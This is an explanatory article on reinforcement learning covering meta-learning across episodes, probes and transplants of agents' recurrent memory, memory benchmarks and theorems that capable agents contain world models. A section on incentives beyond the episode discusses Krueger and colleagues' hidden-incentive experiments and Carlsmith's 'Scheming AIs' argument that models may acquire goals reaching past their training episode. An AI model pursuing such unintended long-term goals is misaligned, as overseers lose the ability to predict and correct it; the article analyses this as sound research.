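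The simulator, rather than the real world, determines what counts as constant. A real car's steering responds much the same every day, but the Tartu simulator draws a new steering gain for each vehicle, so the weights can hold only a way of coping with the whole range. Conversely, red lights in the simulator never last longer than ten seconds, though real ones can, and a policy with a clock could build that limit into its weights.

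### When learning itself becomes a skill

Suppose the reward in the maze without a sign stays in the same arm for five episodes in a row. Each arm takes 10 seconds to walk, so a correct first turn takes 10 seconds and a wrong one 30, for an average of 20. An agent whose memory is wiped after every episode needs 100 seconds on average for all five. An agent that keeps its memory needs an average of 20 seconds for the first and 10 for each of the others, or 60 in total. If training rewards a shorter total time, it favours agents that notice where the reward was and go straight back to it.

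*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) builds this idea into a training method. Each trial consists of several episodes in the same environment. The network's recurrent state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new trial starts in a new environment. The network receives its previous action, the reward and a signal that an episode has ended, and training maximises the reward over the whole trial. Because the environment differs from trial to trial, the agent cannot do well with a fixed habit and has to work out which environment it is in.

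Meta-reinforcement learning involves learning at two speeds. The weights change slowly, over many trials, and come to contain a learning procedure. The recurrent state changes at every step and contains what that procedure has learned so far. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that exploration needs no separate reward, because exploring early in a trial leads to more reward later.

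Duan and colleagues first tested their agent on slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, it won 6.7 times on average, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method from probability theory designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 wins, fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7.

They then put an agent into small, new mazes, where it had to find a target from images. Its successful routes took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. It had trained on trials of two episodes, and when the researchers let it continue for five, its routes lengthened slightly, to about 43 steps. It had learned to use one earlier episode, but additional episodes did not help.

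DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the method on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Hidden rules may determine, for example, that a yellow ball and a black cube turn into something else when they touch. The agent gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, and its memory survives the resets between them. (The team uses "trial" for a single attempt and "episode" for the whole series, the reverse of Duan and colleagues' terms.)

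In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at a task. In tests on new tasks it had up to 13, and on over 80% of these tasks it did better on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. In one task, it tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. AdA and human players improved at similar rates on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA failed at a few that people could solve, including one that required using one object to move another, which its training tasks very rarely involved.

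AdA's single-player version trained for 100 billion steps. If each step is one observation, that is about 420 simulated years, most of it spent learning a skill that takes minutes to use. A standard recurrent network could not adapt to these tasks, but networks that could look back at particular moments did, and they performed better with longer memories. Learning to adapt did not make AdA worse at first attempts, where it matched an agent trained only on single attempts.

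*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) later applied the idea to walking robots. It trained one policy on randomly generated robot bodies and let the policy's memory continue after a fall. On ten robot models absent from training, the policy covered an average of 96% of the distance to its goal without a warm-up, and 98% after five seconds of practice. A two-legged robot without ankles improved most, from 87% to 96%. The memory reaches back at most about 18 seconds, so the policy can adapt to its current body but cannot remember one it controlled much earlier.

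Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a language model three attempts at the same puzzle. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context window for the next attempt. The return for an action in attempt n includes what happens in later attempts:

$$
G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}
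$$

Here g is the return within one attempt, N is the number of attempts, and γ_traj sets how much later attempts count. A low value encourages the model to solve the puzzle at once, and a higher one to explore first. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop.

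Developers can also give some attempts no reward, so that an early attempt serves only to improve later ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers this as an option for agents that search for information. *MAGE* (2026) trains language agents against varied opponents and reports higher win rates against opponents they had never faced.

Memory across many episodes soon takes a lot of computation if the agent has to look back at every step. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one memory within an episode and stores a single summary of each finished episode. The memory within the episode is a small network whose weights change as the agent acts, so not all of the agent's weights are frozen. In a robot-arm benchmark, METTA succeeded on more than half of the test tasks, which came from families of tasks that did not appear in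 training. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, it explored new areas over ten episodes and repeated fewer of its earlier routes.

### Incentives that reach beyond the episode

Jiang and colleagues deliberately reward an agent for helping its later attempts. Could an agent learn to bring about results after the episode even if nobody intended it to?

If the advantage contains only rewards from the current episode, the update rule gives an action no credit for its effects after the episode ends. But other parts of a training system can supply that credit. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this on learners that were supposed to ignore the future. In their simple test, an action lowers reward now and raises it at the next step.

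To see how such a learner can go wrong, suppose that "investing" lowers reward by 1 in this episode and raises it by 3 in the next. Within any one episode, an agent gets 1 more reward by not investing. Over many episodes, an agent that always invests averages 2 per episode, while one that never invests averages 0. Now suppose a developer trains several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection is based on total reward over many episodes, so it favours agents that invest, although no single update does.

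A learner that averages the past rewards of each action can make the same mistake without any outer selection. If it spends a while investing and a while not investing, it averages about 2 for investing and 0 for not investing, because each investment usually followed another. Krueger and colleagues found that both outer selection and Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed their test. The learners passed when the researchers kept moving them between environments, so that the benefit of an investment went to a different learner.

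A Gigaflow car has no comparable opportunity. The simulator replaces it with a new road user after at most six minutes, and no damage, debt or conflict with other road users carries over. A language-model agent that writes files for its next session has such an opportunity, as does a robot that starts each episode where the last one left it.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that such cases call for two meanings of "episode". The incentivised episode is the span over which training pushes a model to optimise. The intuitive episode is a unit that looks natural to the designers, such as one game or one conversation. The two can differ, and only examining the training process can show by how much. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, one attempt at a Minesweeper board looks like an episode, but the incentive covers three attempts. In the Tartu simulator, the drive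 stops after 40 seconds, but the critic's estimate at the cutoff creates an incentive to prepare for the 41st.

Carlsmith also considers goals that extend beyond the incentivised episode. A model may learn to pursue a result without a time limit, because training may not have required one. The counterargument is that pursuing later results usually means giving up some reward now, so training discourages it. But training can do this only if it includes situations where immediate reward and the longer-term goal conflict, and the model acts on the longer-term goal. Krueger and colleagues' experiments don't settle this question, because their learners responded to rewards that the wider training system actually provided.

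Behaviour alone is weak evidence for such a goal. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents chose between three slot machines over repeated episodes. The researchers set the weight of later episodes to zero, so the agents got no credit for the benefits of exploring in those episodes. The agents still explored, with little loss of performance. A plausible explanation is that an agent unsure which machine is best will vary its choices anyway.

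### The case for learning without resets

Some researchers regard the reset as the problem. People and animals live one continuous life, and much of what they need to know is specific to that life. By the rule from the maze, a fact that differs between training copies cannot be stored in their shared weights, even if it never changes for the copy in use. A delivery robot, for example, will always have the same district, worn wheel and impatient customer at number 12. If its weights kept changing after deployment, it could store these facts there.

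Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make a more general argument in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They hypothesize that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, which can neither observe the world's full state nor represent the best action for every situation. Faster computers don't remove this difference, because better sensors supply more data and the other agents in the world become more complicated too. The agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it may do better by continually adapting them to its current situation than by using one fixed set of weights for everything.

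Suppose the robot's weights have room for the details of ten streets, and the city has a thousand. A frozen policy must use that room for whatever helps across the whole city. A policy that keeps learning can use it for the ten streets the robot serves this month. If the robot is transferred, forgetting those streets helps because it makes room for the new ones.

Engineers prefer resets for practical reasons. Pardo and colleagues recommend short episodes even for tasks with no natural end, because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. A robot stuck in a corner learns little from another thousand hours there. Resets also let thousands of copies practise at once, each from a different starting point, so together they gather thousands of seconds of experience in the time a single agent living one continuous life gathers one.

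With current methods, long training runs also don't reliably produce better agents. OpenAI Five's ten-month run ended with a weaker agent than the one trained from scratch, and Berner and colleagues list how to continue a long run without harming the final result as a problem for future research. Learning after deployment adds another risk, because a policy that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did in testing.

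Short episodes can be enough for long tasks if the same situations recur. The hopping robot needed only 200-step episodes to hop for two hours, because each hop resembles the one before. Gigaflow's longest training drive lasted six minutes, yet *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* cites its result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Short episodes may not be enough for the delivery robot, because its tenth month at work could include many situations that never occur in the first six minutes.

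## What working memory holds during an episode

A fact that changes from one episode to the next, such as the size of an object or the layout of a building, can affect an agent's actions only through what the agent senses now or holds in working memory. Nobody assigns the numbers in a recurrent state to particular facts, so researchers can't read what an agent has stored directly. They can train a small network to decode facts from the state, wipe the state or transplant it into another copy of the agent, or infer from behaviour alone how much of the past the agent must remember.

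### What each method can show

A probe is a small network trained to predict a fact from an agent's state. Researchers record the state and the fact at many moments, then train the probe on these pairs while the agent's own weights stay fixed. If the probe beats chance on new episodes, the state contains information about the fact.

The agent might not use the information that probes can decode from its working memory. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, though these networks are not reinforcement learning agents. Probes could decode many facts about each puzzle, but erasing the directions in the state that the probes relied on had only weak effects, about as weak as those of erasing random directions.

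A failed probe is inconclusive too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines the recurrent state of a drone's navigation policy after something else has briefly taken control. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse afterwards because the state has lost information, or because it now encodes the same information differently. The researchers train a second probe on the interrupted flights to distinguish these two cases.

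Wiping the state tests whether the agent relies on it, but doesn't identify which of its contents mattered, and the empty state can cause the network to make errors. Transplanting the state into another copy of the agent tests whether the contents are useful to that copy, provided it can interpret them.

The behavioural method needs no access to the network. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, measure how much an agent's past helps an observer predict its next action:

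$$
M_i = I(a_t;\, z_{t-i} \mid o_t, z_{t-1}, \dots, z_{t-i+1}), \qquad \sum_{i \ge 1} M_i \le \log_2 K
$$

Here z stands for the observation, action and reward at an earlier step. Mᵢ is the number of bits that z from i steps ago adds to a prediction of the current action, given the current observation and everything that happened after that earlier step. K is the smallest number of possible memory states that any agent would need to behave this way. The past can influence the action only through memory, and a memory with K possible states carries at most log₂ K bits, so the sum of the Mᵢ is at most log₂ K.

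In the maze, a light at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. The observation at the junction doesn't reveal the right direction, but an observer who saw the light can predict the turn. The past therefore supplies one bit, so the agent must have at least two possible memory contents. The estimate would drop to a tenth of a bit if it were averaged over a ten-step corridor in which only the last action depends on the light. Dann and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the observer looks only at selected moments, such as arrivals at the junction.

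The paper applies the method to DQN policies for 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded episodes of each. DQN takes four screens as input, and the older ones affected its actions much more in some games than in others. The estimate is a minimum because it misses anything the agent stores that never affects an action. The method counts how often each history occurs, so in its present form it doesn't suit a robot with continuous sensor readings.

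### A robot hand and a cube of unknown size

OpenAI trained its robot hand's policy on simulated cubes that varied in size, weight and other properties, but the policy did not receive these properties as inputs. The policy used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design that learns what to keep in its state and what to discard. Akkaya and colleagues probed this state to find out whether the policy had inferred the hidden properties.

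The Rubik's cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres in size and from 36 to 158 grams in mass. For each property, a probe predicted whether the value was above or below average. At the start of an episode, the probes were little better than chance. Within seconds, accuracy passed 80% for size but reached only 50–60% for mass.

Another probe predicted which of eight equal ranges, each about two millimetres wide, contained the size. A random guess leaves three bits of uncertainty. Using the state reduced this by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds, and the uncertainty then levelled off at two bits, equivalent to ruling out half of the ranges. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much as it needs. That is plausible, but a more powerful probe might have extracted more information, or the hand's sensors may not have provided finer detail.

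*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* attributes the low accuracy for mass to its smaller effect on the task, since a heavier cube makes a face harder to turn, but less so than a larger cube does. A second policy, which turned a plain block to a given orientation, supports this explanation because it stored more about mass. It tossed the block around and so had to avoid using too much force, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moved its cube deliberately. However, tossing an object may also make its mass easier to sense, so the comparison can't fully show whether the block policy stored more about mass because it needed to or because it could sense mass more easily.

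The researchers also probed four block-turning policies trained with different amounts of variation in the simulator. After 4.8 seconds, accuracy for the block's size was 68% for the policy trained with the least variation, and rose to 75%, 79% and 83% as variation increased. This fits the idea that varied training teaches a policy to identify its surroundings. However, the three policies with reported training times also trained for longer as variation increased, from less than a day to almost two weeks, which may explain part of the difference.

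To test whether the policy used what it had stored, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to roughly 4 seconds, with the weights frozen throughout. They calculated these times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest cubes would have dropped out early and made the policy appear to improve.

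In some trials, the researchers wiped the policy's recurrent state after the tenth and thirtieth flips. The next flip took much longer, and the times then fell again as the policy gathered new information. The flip after a wipe was still not as slow as those at the start of the trial, because the cube was already in a good position in the hand. Some of the original 1.6-second gain therefore probably came from the cube's position rather than from memory. The hand almost never failed after a wipe.

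The policy failed more often when the researchers left its state alone and instead changed the physics, drawing new values for all the varied properties. The next flip again took longer, and then the times recovered. After a change of physics, the policy acts on wrong information about the cube, whereas after a wipe it has none.

In a third test, Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint partway through. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the hand never quite caught up with one whose joint had been disabled from the start, and even that hand never matched an intact one. They suggest that information from before the joint was disabled may have become locked into the state. Alternatively, the hand with the joint disabled from the start may have been ahead because it had already had ten flips to adjust.

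On the physical robot, the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling for a while to turn one face. The team guessed that several seconds with a nearly stationary cube had pushed the information needed for flips out of memory, but they didn't measure this.

### Finding a way through unfamiliar buildings without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that depend far more heavily on memory. Each agent moves through a simulated copy of a real building and has to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start". It senses only its own movement, from which it knows its position and heading relative to the start. It has no camera or sense of touch. At each step, it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

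After about two billion steps of training, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in buildings they had not trained in. When the researchers limited the agents to the current observation, success fell to almost zero. An agent without memory that walks into a wall receives nearly the same observation at the next step, so it is likely to walk into the wall again.

The agents' routes were moderately efficient. The measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken and counts a failure as zero. The blind agents scored 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera. A simple program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it reaches scored 46%, even when it was given the better direction around each wall.

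The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, and appeared to detect them by collision. A linear probe on the state predicted whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The agent can detect a collision because a blocked step forward changes its position less than usual.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the memory reached by rebuilding the agent's state from only its most recent observations. Performance kept improving until the state covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The figure is imprecise because a state rebuilt this way resembles the state of an agent that has just started somewhere else. Agents trained with a fixed memory limit did better than agents given the same limit only after training, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest the team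 could train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

The transplant experiment tested whether the state held anything like a map. A donor agent walked from a start to a goal. A recipient of the same design then began at the same start, with the donor's final state instead of an empty one. The recipients had trained separately to use such states, and the buildings were new to both agents. The recipients scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the donors.

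That comparison makes the memory look more useful than it is, because it leaves out the 5% of episodes in which the donor never reached the goal. A fairer comparison is with two control groups, one that started with an empty state and one that received the state of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the donor's route. Recipients of a trained agent's memory scored about 13 percentage points higher than either group. The memory was equally useful for walking from the goal back to the start.

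Recipients skipped the donors' detours and sometimes cut across space that the donors had never entered, for example by crossing a room diagonally. Where the donor had taken an inefficient route, the recipient was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on that route. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the donor's state. The drawn plan overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the network used an untrained network's state.

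The state therefore contains enough information about the building to support shortcuts. It is less certain whether the donor used the information this way, because the recipients had extra training in using it.

The agents remembered detours, in which they went somewhere and came back, less well than the rest of their route. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one detour, and detours lasted 101 steps on average. A network used to decode the agent's past positions from its state made larger errors for positions on detours than for the rest of the route. A detour contributes nothing to the route that eventually works, which may be why the agent retains less about it.

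Normally, positions are measured from a new starting point in each episode, so a blind agent can't recognize even a building it has trained in. In another control, the researchers trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents took almost the shortest possible routes without following walls, and they succeeded in 100% of episodes in that building and 0% elsewhere. The layout never changed, so training could store it in the weights, as with the reward that is always in the left arm of the maze, and the agents didn't need to discover a map.

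### Reading OpenAI Five's next attack from its state

The recurrent state can also contain information about what is likely to happen next. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks on OpenAI Five's recurrent state, and these networks predicted whether the agent's team would soon attack a building, where a hero was heading, and whether a hero was about to kill or die.

Like the critic, these networks learned from short segments of play. If the event hadn't happened by the end of a segment, they used their own prediction at that point. The target for an event is 1 just before it happens and shrinks slightly with each step back in time, to about 0.61 a minute earlier.

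In 1,000 games of self-play, predictions based on OpenAI Five's states became more accurate and came earlier as training progressed. The researchers then followed the predictions through the two games against the world champions in April 2019. In the first game, the network predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. By then, it was also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower but stopped when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. It also once predicted the death of a hero who narrowly escaped.

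Raiman and colleagues regard this as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. It is good evidence that the state contains information about the future, but that information isn't necessarily a plan. The networks also predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings, which OpenAI Five was certainly not planning. Anyone who knows the heroes' positions can predict that a group walking towards a tower will probably attack it. To show that the state contains a plan, researchers would have to change the relevant part of it and see whether the team attacked something else, a test the study doesn't include.

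### Keeping a fact and replacing it

The robot hand's trouble with changed physics suggests that storing a fact and replacing it are separate skills. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues tested this in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a chain of mazes called Endless T-Maze. A cue at the start of each corridor shows whether to turn left or right at the end. The next corridor has a new cue, so the old one is no longer useful. With a single corridor, the agent only needs to remember the cue.

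The researchers trained agents with several kinds of memory:

- an LSTM
- Fast and Forgetful Memory, which stores the past as traces that fade over time
- Stable Hadamard Memory, which stores it in a grid of numbers and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken
- GTrXL, a transformer that looks back at stored network activity

The table shows the share of episodes in which an agent took every turn correctly, for corridors of random length up to ten steps. The agents trained on the same number of corridors as in the test. The last row shows the success rate of an agent that guesses at every junction.

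| Memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 5 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 91% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| GTrXL | 57% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |

Fast and Forgetful Memory retained a single cue perfectly but failed completely when it had to replace an old cue with a new one. It did much better when all corridors were the same length, with 100% success for three and five corridors of ten steps each. Memory that fades regularly plausibly suits cues that arrive at regular intervals. GTrXL did little better than guessing even with one corridor, so its failure comes more from difficulty learning the task at all than from difficulty replacing old cues.

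The LSTM's advantage seems to come from its gates. At each step, it updates its stored values c as follows:

$$
c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t
$$

The network computes the forget gate f and the input gate i, both between 0 and 1, from its current input and its previous output. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and c̃ is the new content. The old value stays when f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, and the new content replaces it when f is close to 0 and i is close to 1. Training can therefore teach the network to open the input gate when it receives a cue and to keep the gate closed in the corridor. In the same study, a recurrent network without gates coped with far fewer changes in the number and length of corridors, and a network with a simpler set of gates performed between the two.

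Every agent scored 0% on a harder test, Color-Cubes. In this test, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to find three coloured cubes one after another. It sees the colours only at certain moments, and cubes that aren't the current target sometimes jump to a new square. The agent can't simply discard what it knows about those cubes, because one of them may be the next target. With a single cube and nothing to replace in memory, all the agents except the LSTM and the one without memory scored 100%. The LSTM scored 52%, so it isn't the best memory for every task.

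In *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), the same group separated three ways an agent may have to handle a stored fact after a new observation: keep it unchanged, replace it with a value that doesn't depend on the old one, or transform it. The agent has to transform the fact if, for example, a symbol in the corridor means "turn the opposite way from the cue". An agent that discarded the cue on seeing this symbol could no longer work out where to turn.

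In five mazes with such symbols and a choice between left and right, the LSTM transformed cues correctly in every episode of one maze and in 78–84% of episodes in the other four. It also had trouble with longer delays. After training on ten corridors of ten steps, it succeeded in fewer than half of the episodes when the corridors had 20 steps, and in none when they had 30. This is probably because the forget gate multiplies the stored value at every step, so a gate slightly below 1 shrinks the value only a little over ten steps but much more over 30.

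The group's new agent, also called ALER, adds ten memory slots to an LSTM. A write changes slot m by

$$
m \leftarrow (1-w)\,m + w\,x
$$

where x is the new content and w the weight that the write gives to this slot. The weights of all ten slots add up to 1, and the researchers set the formula that computes them so that it favours putting nearly all the weight on one slot. A single write can then replace one value while the others stay almost the same. ALER succeeded in every episode with 30-step corridors, and in 99–100% of episodes in the five mazes where the LSTM had to transform cues. Other tests of transforming a cue were harder for it. It succeeded in 83% of episodes when the junction had four branches instead of two, in none with eight or sixteen, and in 57–94%, depending on the maze, when it had to work from images.

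The researchers probed the slots just before and after a new cue arrived. The probe identified the new cue 52% of the time before the write, about chance, and 99% of the time afterwards. When the researchers stopped the policy from reading the slots, success dropped by 24 percentage points in a long Endless T-Maze and by 17 and 28 points in two of the tests with symbols. The policy therefore used the slots but also had other sources of information. In one of those tests, a probe could decode the original cue with 98% accuracy from the LSTM's state and 85% from the slots.

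### Does memory keep what the task rewards?

Much of this evidence suggests that working memory keeps information that helps the agent earn reward. The robot hand's state contains more information about a cube's size than about its mass, and the blind agents remember more about useful parts of a route than about detours. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as recurrent agents learned to estimate the value of their actions, their states came to carry more information about the hidden facts that mattered for acting well and less about those that didn't.

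Some information gets into the state without any reward for keeping it. Wijmans and colleagues drew floor plans from the states of agents with depth cameras. The plans from a trained agent overlapped with the real ones by 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for plans from an untrained network that received the same kind of input. The trained agent did better on a different measure of accuracy, by 61.8% to 53.1%. Although the untrained network had learned nothing about what is useful, its state still contained a good deal of information about the building because the network's inputs pass through it.

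The more serious counterexamples are agents that don't store what they need. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a task in which an agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If the agent steps off, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. The researchers kept the task the same and varied the reward. The table gives the success rates of an LSTM and two newer kinds of memory network.

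| Reward | LSTM | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Also for progress along the path | 26% | 75% | 67% |
| Also for returning to known squares | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| For the goal, with a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four rewards favour the same ideal behaviour, which requires remembering the path, but only the reward for progress gave the agents a direct reason to remember it as they went along. Rewarding them just as often for returning to known squares made them do worse. With the penalty, they stayed on squares they already knew to be safe, so they found no more of the path to remember. A bonus for visiting new places fixed this, raising the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet from 0% to between 55% and 59%. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured success and didn't examine the networks' states, so some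 agents may have stored part of the path and failed to use it.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured both. In one of his tasks, the agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones. It chooses about half of them itself, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the number of ones is even at the end. It only has to remember whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which takes one bit.

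The recurrent network could do this, since it learned to report the answer perfectly when Allchin trained it to do so directly. But with a simple reinforcement learning method, it earned no more than random play would, and the probe's accuracy stayed at chance. Training it five times as long made no difference. PPO earned about 80% of the best possible reward. The task may be hard to learn from reward because one random digit later in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward carries almost no information about an earlier choice.

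Allchin then generated 153 new tasks of this kind, each with a hidden state that changes with every symbol. In 103 of them, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never ignore what came earlier in the episode. PPO agents failed to learn the hidden state in 86 of these 103 tasks and in 20 of the other 50. Allchin counted a task as a failure when the probe's improvement over always guessing the most common state was less than half the maximum possible. The networks had enough capacity for every task.

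In some other tasks, the agents stored the state but still did badly. One agent, which had to make a sequence end in 1000, earned only 41% of the best possible reward, even though a probe could read the state of the task well from its network. For a similar task, Allchin edited the network's activity so that the probe would read a different state, and checked whether the agent's choice changed to match. It did in 4–47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4–7% for random edits of the same size. So agents from some runs used the stored state, while agents from others apparently ignored it.

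Poor performance alone doesn't show which of these problems an agent has. Good performance is more informative, because the agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only two of the 106 new tasks where they failed to learn the hidden state.

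## What a capable agent must know and remember

Theorems from 2025 and 2026 go further than Allchin's experiments. They show that, for some families of goals, no agent can succeed reliably without information about how its world works. Earlier theory had shown only that such information is enough, because an agent with the correct belief state can act optimally.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether agents need an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they don't, because the world is its own best model and an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting to it.

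### What counts as a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, each within a known distance of the true value. A transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent contains a world model in this sense if someone can work out the estimates from its choices alone.

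The definition doesn't require an explicit simulator like the one a model-based agent uses to try out plans before acting. The information may be spread across all the weights, and the agent may never use it to plan.

It also differs from what a probe decodes, which is usually a fact about the present. A network from which a probe can decode the position of every chess piece may still lack the rules for how the pieces move. Researchers also have to fit a probe to each network with labelled examples, so it can be unclear how much of the result comes from the network rather than the probe. Richens and colleagues' procedure uses no labels or internal activity, and it is the same for every agent that meets their premises.

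### The four premises

1. The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
2. The agent observes the full state.
3. The agent receives a goal as an input, and its policy picks one definite action for each combination of history and goal.
4. The agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less.

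A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a state or taking an action, each of which must happen now, next or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy:

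$$
\Pr(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \max_{\pi} \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi)
$$

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

### How a choice between two bets reveals a probability

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most k of its next ten pushes, or it can press a red button and then have the door open on more than k of them. After each push, the robot returns to the door and tries again. It has to press a button before the first push, so its choice is a bet on how often the door will open.

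| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Perfect agent | Agent with failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green | Green |

The perfect agent switches to green at k = 3, which gives the correct estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. The less reliable agent may choose the worse bet whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

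The rest of the building doesn't affect these odds, because the robot can always get back to the door and the goal has no deadline. Researchers need only the policy's first action under each goal, so they don't have to watch any pushing. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

The general error bound is

$$
\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
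$$

where P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.5 divided by 50, or 0.01, so the error is at most 0.1. A depth of 101 allows only 50 trials, because each trial takes two steps and the button takes one.

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 would still reveal the same probability to within 0.1.

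The bound is much less informative about rare events, which for a car may be the ones that matter most. If one push in a hundred sets off an alarm, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the alarm's probability. Even a perfect agent's bets reveal little. The chance of no alarm in 50 pushes is about 60%, so the agent always bets on "at most k", just as it would if the door had no alarm.

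To some extent, these goals directly test whether an agent knows the probabilities, so it is no surprise that an agent that handles them well does know them. But the proof needs only a few such goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. Nobody has yet shown that the ordinary tasks on which people train agents form such a set.

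Their experiment used a random world with 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the fourth premise, so the method can work when only the average failure rate is low. However, each agent planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tested whether the procedure can recover an existing model and couldn't show that an agent without one would acquire it.

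### Why one-step agents escape

Now suppose the door only has to be open at the next moment, and the robot can push or kick it. The robot should push if pushing works 30% of the time and kicking 20%, and also if the figures are 90% and 80%. A perfect agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work, so we can infer little from its choice about the size of either probability.

Richens and colleagues prove this by considering worlds in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. A perfect one-step agent's choices are therefore compatible with any probability between 0 and 1 for any given transition, so no procedure can recover a model from them.

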